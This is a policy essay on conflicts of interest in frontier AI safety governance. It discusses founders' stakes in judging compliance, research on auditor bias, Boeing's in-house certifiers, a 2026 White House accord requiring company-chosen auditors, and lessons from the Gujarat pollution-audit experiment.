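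The assumption may even be backwards. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay. He also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models that day, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Whatever caused the rise, Amodei had $20 billion at stake and was clearly willing to risk a fall only eleven days after the offering. Still, he chose the timing and terms of that pause and could present it as leadership. A finding that the company had broken its own policy would be harder to present favorably to investors.

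### How a stake biases an honest judge

Research on conflicts of interest mostly concerns people who believe they are being objective, and it would be unfair to assume that Amodei is consciously weighing $202 million against other people's lives.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call the process moral seduction. One way this can happen is that people tend to accept welcome results and look for mistakes in unwelcome ones.

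Suppose a weak filter has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A safety officer accepts every pass but, after a failure, asks the team to check its work and run the test again. If the officer goes by the second result, the chance of approving the weak filter is:

> 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 36%

The officer has nearly doubled the chance of a wrong approval without lying or ignoring any evidence. Rechecking surprising failures is good practice, but the officer should recheck surprising passes just as often.

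Experiments suggest that people take sides very easily. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes one in which students read the same information about a fictional company and estimated its value, some as the seller's auditor and some as the buyer's. The researchers then asked for their private opinions and rewarded them for coming close to the estimates of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave values averaging 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.

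*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) likewise found that the bias persisted when people had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues helps to show when the bias gets in. Pairs of students studied a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They tried to negotiate a settlement and also predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Some learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and the others only afterwards:

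| | Learned their side first | Read the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $18,555 | $6,936 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Both groups had the same evidence and the same incentives, so most of the bias seems to have arisen while people were reading. This is a problem for founders who judge safety reports, because they always have a stake before they read the evidence.

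These tasks were artificial and the rewards were small, and someone responsible for preventing a catastrophe may well try harder to be fair than a student playing a role. But professional training doesn't seem to prevent this bias. In another experiment that Bazerman and his colleagues described, working auditors were 30% more likely to approve a company's accounting when they imagined the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

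Critics have questioned how much reform this research can support. One of them, Nelson, argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson's call for more data is reasonable for AI developers, since nobody has measured how much a financial stake biases their safety officers. The experiments give good reason to expect some bias in the company's favour, but no basis for estimating its size.

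They also cast doubt on the easiest solution, appointing people of integrity. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the US financial regulator, pointed out that treating conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption implies that moral appeals or threats of punishment will solve the problem. Neither will do much to sway someone who sincerely believes the biased conclusion.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

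The closest industrial parallel is in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. It does this because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. AI developers can make the same argument for judging their own models. But Boeing pays the employees who certify parts for the FAA and controls their careers.

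Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking certification for its 737 MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The public learned of the results only because a whistleblower gave them to Congress.

By then two of the aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

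The House transportation committee's September 2020 report described several cases in which Boeing's authorised employees failed to pass important information to the FAA. Boeing also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

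Boeing also avoided presenting MCAS to the FAA as a new function, because a new function could have meant more certification work and more pilot training. One of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused any particular bad approval, and most respondents didn't report any pressure. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegating certification was effective and should continue. That may be right on the whole, since American airlines built an excellent safety record over decades of delegation. But delegation seems to have worked worst on Boeing's most important product, and a good overall record can easily hide that.

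Boeing later reorganised the management of its authorised employees. In a February 2024 report, an expert panel ordered by Congress said the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had left some, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide whom the company furloughs first.

Boeing's certifiers felt this pressure mainly through their jobs, so taking away an AI safety officer's shares would solve only part of the problem. An officer without shares can still worry about a pay rise, a promotion or a manager who is behind schedule.

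The FAA could take back any decision it had delegated to Boeing, which made Boeing's arrangement stronger than Anthropic's in that respect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer answers to no regulator when he interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy. The FAA forbids its employees to own shares in aircraft manufacturers, but that ban doesn't cover the Boeing employees who do some of the FAA's work.

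### Would shareholders be careful anyway?

Defenders of employee shareholding can reply that people who own a lot of the company have a strong reason to prevent a disaster, because it would ruin the company. This is partly right, since owners gain from catching a fault that would drive customers away. OpenAI, for example, had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model did not follow instructions.

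But the incentive is weaker than it looks. Suppose again that a delay costs 1% of the company's value, and that releasing the model now carries a probability *p* of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. A judge who cared only about money would compare two expected losses:

> Delay: 1% × value of the judge's shares
>
> Release: *p* × value of the judge's shares

The value of the judge's shares appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Releasing the model is the better financial bet whenever *p*, the risk of disaster, is below 1%, whether the judge owns $20,000 or $20 billion of shares. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, a 0.9% risk means 90 expected deaths, which the calculation leaves out.

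If the company would survive the disaster and lose only half its value, the judge would accept a risk of up to 2%. Boeing survived the MAX crisis, which cost it more than $20 billion, and the prospect of such a loss had not prevented the crashes. An AI developer might lose even less if nobody could trace a weapon back to its model.

People also dread losing everything, which should make a founder more careful than this arithmetic implies. But Anthropic's founders no longer face that risk, since each took about $280 million out of the company in the offering.

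Another defence is that Anthropic's founders don't want the money for themselves. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If Amodei does so, a 1% fall will cost him about $40 million and his chosen causes about $161 million. The pledges aren't legally binding, but he has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that a donor can't take back. (The 237.3 million in the example leave these out.)

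His generosity may well be sincere, and it makes greed a less likely motive, but he still has a conflict of interest. Someone who hopes to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has an admirable reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to excuse a lenient judgement that serves a good cause. Like Lord Hoffmann in the Pinochet case, such a person has a stake in the outcome without expecting to profit from it.

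The strongest objection to barring shareholders from judging compliance is that such a rule would exclude most people who understand an unreleased model, because they own shares in the company that built it.

Such a rule, though, could let people with a financial stake present evidence as long as someone else makes the decision. The US government regulates technical industries even though its employees generally can't work on a matter involving a particular company if they own more than $15,000 of its shares. It can grant a waiver when it badly needs someone's expertise. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and publish each waiver it grants.

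### Remedies

The usual remedies each deal with part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The interested person's vote | Their influence over colleagues and evidence |
| Blind trust | Control over investments and knowledge of them | The original stake, until the trustee sells it |
| Fixed cash pay | A personal gain from future launches | Fear of dismissal, and any shares the judge already owns |
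| Protected tenure | Fear of dismissal | All financial stakes in the company |

Recusal works only if someone without the conflict can take over. Kaplan would achieve little by stepping aside and leaving a Risk Report to Amodei, because Amodei owns almost exactly as much of Anthropic. The founders would have to step aside together and leave the decision to the trustees or someone they appoint.

A blind trust works for a politician with a mixed portfolio because the politician soon loses track of what the trustee has bought and sold. But a founder who puts $20 billion of Anthropic shares into one knows what it holds, so the trust would help only if the trustee had to sell most of the shares quickly. That could produce an enormous tax bill. The US government lets officials postpone the tax when they sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, but a company's safety officer can't do so.

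Fixed pay is much easier to arrange for a new appointee than for a founder. Anthropic could pay its next RSO entirely in cash, with raises that follow a published formula. The formula matters because managers can use ordinary salary decisions to punish people, as the Boeing panel noticed.

Protected tenure reduces the threat of dismissal. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. He therefore has little reason to please the agencies he audits. An AI company could appoint the officer who judges compliance for a shorter term, such as five years, with no reappointment. A bad officer would then be harder to replace, so someone other than the chief executive, such as the trustees at Anthropic, should be able to remove the officer for misconduct or incompetence.

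In 2020 Congress protected Boeing's certifiers in a different way, by making it illegal for managers to interfere with their work and requiring the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects. No law protects an AI developer's safety officer from interference in this way.

Disclosure is easier to adopt than any of these remedies but may backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if their conflict was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. Anthropic's disclosures still help outsiders decide how far to trust its verdicts, but they don't give outsiders a reason to expect better verdicts.

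Anthropic could also improve the verdicts themselves by requiring Amodei and Kaplan each to write down the best reasons to reject a Risk Report before approving it, and send those notes to the board. They already receive their colleagues' criticism of each report. In a later version of the motorcycle experiment, Babcock and her colleagues asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Writing the notes would take only an afternoon, but it would do little for public confidence, since Amodei and Kaplan would still own their shares.

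The most promising arrangement for Anthropic would combine fixed pay with protected tenure. Anthropic could give the RSO's power to interpret the policy and rule on breaches to someone who isn't a founder, owns no shares, earns a fixed salary and serves one term. Amodei could keep the business decision about when to launch, but he could no longer decide that a launch complied with the policy. The new officer would still rely on tests run by employees who own shares, and so would need authority to order new tests and bring in outsiders to run them.

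## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a two-page document at the White House, agreeing to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to check the controls on their most advanced AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Most other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. An experiment with pollution audits in India found that this arrangement can make an audit almost worthless, and tested a fix.

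### Four layers and two deadlines

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, but Microsoft's did not. They agreed to four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways.
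2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with Trump's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for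 external auditor*.

The auditor may start work a month before the company must have standards to audit against, and the company writes those standards itself. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have 31 days before the board committee is due to meet. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no deadline for auditors to finish. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely on what the internal teams report.

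### What the companies have not decided

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. None of the six companies appears to have named one by early December, and they have not announced what qualifications an auditor needs or whether a company may dismiss one during an audit.

They also haven't settled what the auditor may see. The public terms set no minimum, so an auditor who only attended a presentation and read a few policies might still satisfy the accord. An auditor with access to unreleased models, internal logs and staff could learn much more.

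The auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any control the auditor finds has failed. The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and it doesn't require the company to hold back the model until the control is fixed. Nobody has promised to send the findings to the government or the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the task force has no statutory authority, so it can't order companies to comply.

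Even a thorough audit of this kind would not establish whether a company had complied with its safety framework. Suppose a company promised to have filters in place before releasing a model, released it without them, and installed effective ones a week later. An auditor who arrived after that could truthfully report that the controls work, and would have no reason to mention that the company had broken its framework.

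The accord would change little at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already have board committees on safety. It could change more at xAI, whose framework doesn't identify anyone who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. If xAI forms an internal team and a board committee, outsiders can at least ask who is on them.

### Anthropic's two reviews

Anthropic already had two kinds of outside review in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and neither is quite what the accord describes:

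| | Procedural compliance review | External review of a Risk Report | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Whether the risk assessment is sound | Whether the safety controls work |
| When it happens | About once a year | When a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, or when the trust asks | Auditor hired by 31 December, with no date to finish |
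| Who picks the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The company |
| Conflict rules | None stated | Detailed | "Independent", not defined |
| Does the public see it? | Not promised | Yes, though the trust may ask for a private one | Not promised |

The procedural review is the only one of the three that checks whether a company followed its framework, but it covers only part of the framework. For example, a procedural reviewer could have confirmed that the right executives approved the August 2026 verdict that METR later questioned, but not that the verdict was correct.

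Procedure is still worth checking. An outsider with the records but little knowledge of weapons or AI research could have found three of the four lapses that Anthropic admitted in 2024. Such a reviewer is also much easier to hire than an expert in those fields.

Anthropic has promised these annual reviews since October 2024, so it should have completed at least one by now. METR may have done one, since AIWI mentioned that Anthropic had given METR information about the reporting channel for a review of the policy. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of any review, and the policy does not require it to. An unpublished review can help the board, but it gives outsiders no more reason to believe Anthropic kept its promises.

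Anthropic has the most detailed rules on the independence of Risk Report reviewers of any developer covered here. It bans financial interests and close personal ties, and requires experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic excludes teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies".

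The word "entirely" makes that rule weak, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would pass. Even a small share can create a problem. Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of the Houston office that did the audit, so the partners who had to challenge Enron depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did.

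The rules also have no specific provision for reviewers who hope to work at Anthropic. This is a realistic case, since a member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic. Anthropic's general ban on conflicts of interest might cover such cases, but Anthropic decides what counts as a conflict.

These reviewers also receive the Risk Report late, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it and after the two executives have approved it. They may recommend ways to reduce the risk, and they may criticise Anthropic publicly, including for how it treated them during the review. But Anthropic doesn't have to adopt their recommendations or respond to them. It says it will try to have their review completed before the board's and may later require this, which would at least let directors read the criticism together with the report.

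### The case for letting companies pay

Company-paid audits can start quickly. The hiring deadline is about three months after the six companies signed the accord. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make developers embed outside evaluators in their work. But Trump opposes new AI legislation, and Duball described Congress as being at an impasse, so an imperfect audit in January may be better than waiting until 2029 for a good one.

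Auditors also get access more easily when the company has agreed to the audit. A company will show more to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality contract, and whom it can sue for leaking, than to one imposed on it. Anthropic let METR read its private Risk Report, whereas an auditor forced on the company might have spent weeks arguing over documents.

AI companies can also afford specialists whom a government agency would struggle to hire, and they know which specialists understand their models. Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Having companies pay is fair as well, since the people who profit from a risky product then bear the cost of checking it.

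These are good reasons for a company to pay its auditor and cooperate with it, but much weaker reasons to let the company choose the auditor. A developer can recognise an expert, but it can also recognise an expert who won't cause trouble, and outsiders can't tell which it wanted.

False reports usually go undetected. This undermines the argument from defenders of the usual arrangement that an auditor depends on its reputation and would be foolish to risk it for one client. The Indian experiment measured how auditors behave under these conditions.

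### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The auditor reported to the state's pollution control board, which could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on this system with the board, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system. The other half carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

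- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat measurements showed that their readings were accurate.

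The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, which let them see how honest the ordinary auditors were. Those auditors had reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59%.

If the violations they did report were all real, these auditors passed 52 of every 59 violations, or 88%. That is worse than the lenient judge in the earlier example, who passed 80% of breaches. It is possible to work out what a clean audit was worth:

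> Violations reported as clean ÷ all clean reports = 52 ÷ 93 = 56%

Before reading the audit a plant had paid for, an official would have estimated a 59% chance that the plant was breaking the limit. A clean audit would have lowered that estimate only to 56%, so it provided almost no information.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they too reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so the old system's problem was not simply that it attracted dishonest people.

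Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a moderate improvement, according to a separate survey at the end of the experiment. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The board tended to punish only extreme violations, so these plants were the most likely to be penalized if an auditor reported honestly.

The researchers introduced the experiment's changes as a package, so they couldn't establish how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the central pool or the repeat measurements. A reformer who adopts only the cheapest part can't count on the same result.

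### What AI audits could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy, because six rich companies could easily afford to pay into it. An auditor paid from the pool would have less reason to please any one of them. This matters more in AI than in Gujarat because there are so few clients. An auditor with three AI developers as equal clients would lose a third of its income if one of them left.

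Assigning auditors at random is harder, since few organisations can judge an advanced model. METR, one of the best known, takes no payment for its evaluations, so a company can't hire it in the usual way. Developers would also want to vet anyone who handles their secrets. But random assignment would help even with a short list of auditors. If one of three qualified auditors is lenient, a company that wants leniency can hire that one every time, whereas random assignment would give it that auditor only a third of the time.

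Elon Musk has suggested getting around the shortage by having rival developers test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, and they gain nothing directly from giving a competitor a favorable review. But they would learn one another's secrets, and a company whose own model will be tested next has a reason to go easy on the others.

Repeat measurements could work for tests that produce a score. Suppose an auditor reports 50 such tests and has made 10 of them look better than they were. If a second team reruns 5 of the 50 at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the bad results is:

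> 1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) = 69%

An auditor who expected a second team to repeat the tests would be taking a serious risk by cheating. But if the second team's score differed, it would be hard to know why, whereas Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and an accepted way of sampling a chimney. If a second team gets a model to do something dangerous that the auditor could not, the auditor may have cheated, or the second team may just have found a better prompt. METR's own estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, without any cheating. For the same reason, it would be hard to pay AI auditors for accuracy, at least until people agree on the right answers.

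Common standards would help, and some people have started to write them. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, which it developed with several prominent AI companies. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, but only their internal standards have a deadline. Until the shared standards exist, one company's auditor could fail a control that another's would pass.

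The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator. The auditors there reported to a board that could shut a factory, whereas an AI auditor will report to a committee of the company's own directors. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the factories feared the board's response. A developer with no such board to fear might read an honest report and change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a way to tell affected outsiders when a model fails a check.

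### Paying without choosing

American law already partly separates paying a financial auditor from choosing one. After Enron, Congress made independent directors responsible for appointing a listed company's auditor, so that managers could no longer hire the people who checked their accounts. It also created a public board, funded mainly by fees on listed companies, to inspect the auditors' work. These inspections serve much the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

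AI developers could copy the first part before 31 December without waiting for a law. Under the accord, the independent board committee receives the auditor's report, but nobody has said that it will also choose the auditor. At Anthropic, the two outside directors on the safety and risk committee could choose, and at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee could. This would be a modest improvement, because directors still have a duty to the company, but it would stop the executives who approve a launch from also choosing the auditor who checks its safeguards.

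Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Certification alone would keep out incompetent auditors, but each company could still pick its favourite from the list. If the authority also collected the fees and assigned the auditors, developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

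The authority's founders have not set out any enforcement powers, and they plan to run it without government oversight, although FINRA itself answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies would presumably influence who leads the authority, so they could still influence which auditors it chooses. But no single company could punish an auditor for a harsh report by hiring a different one the next year.
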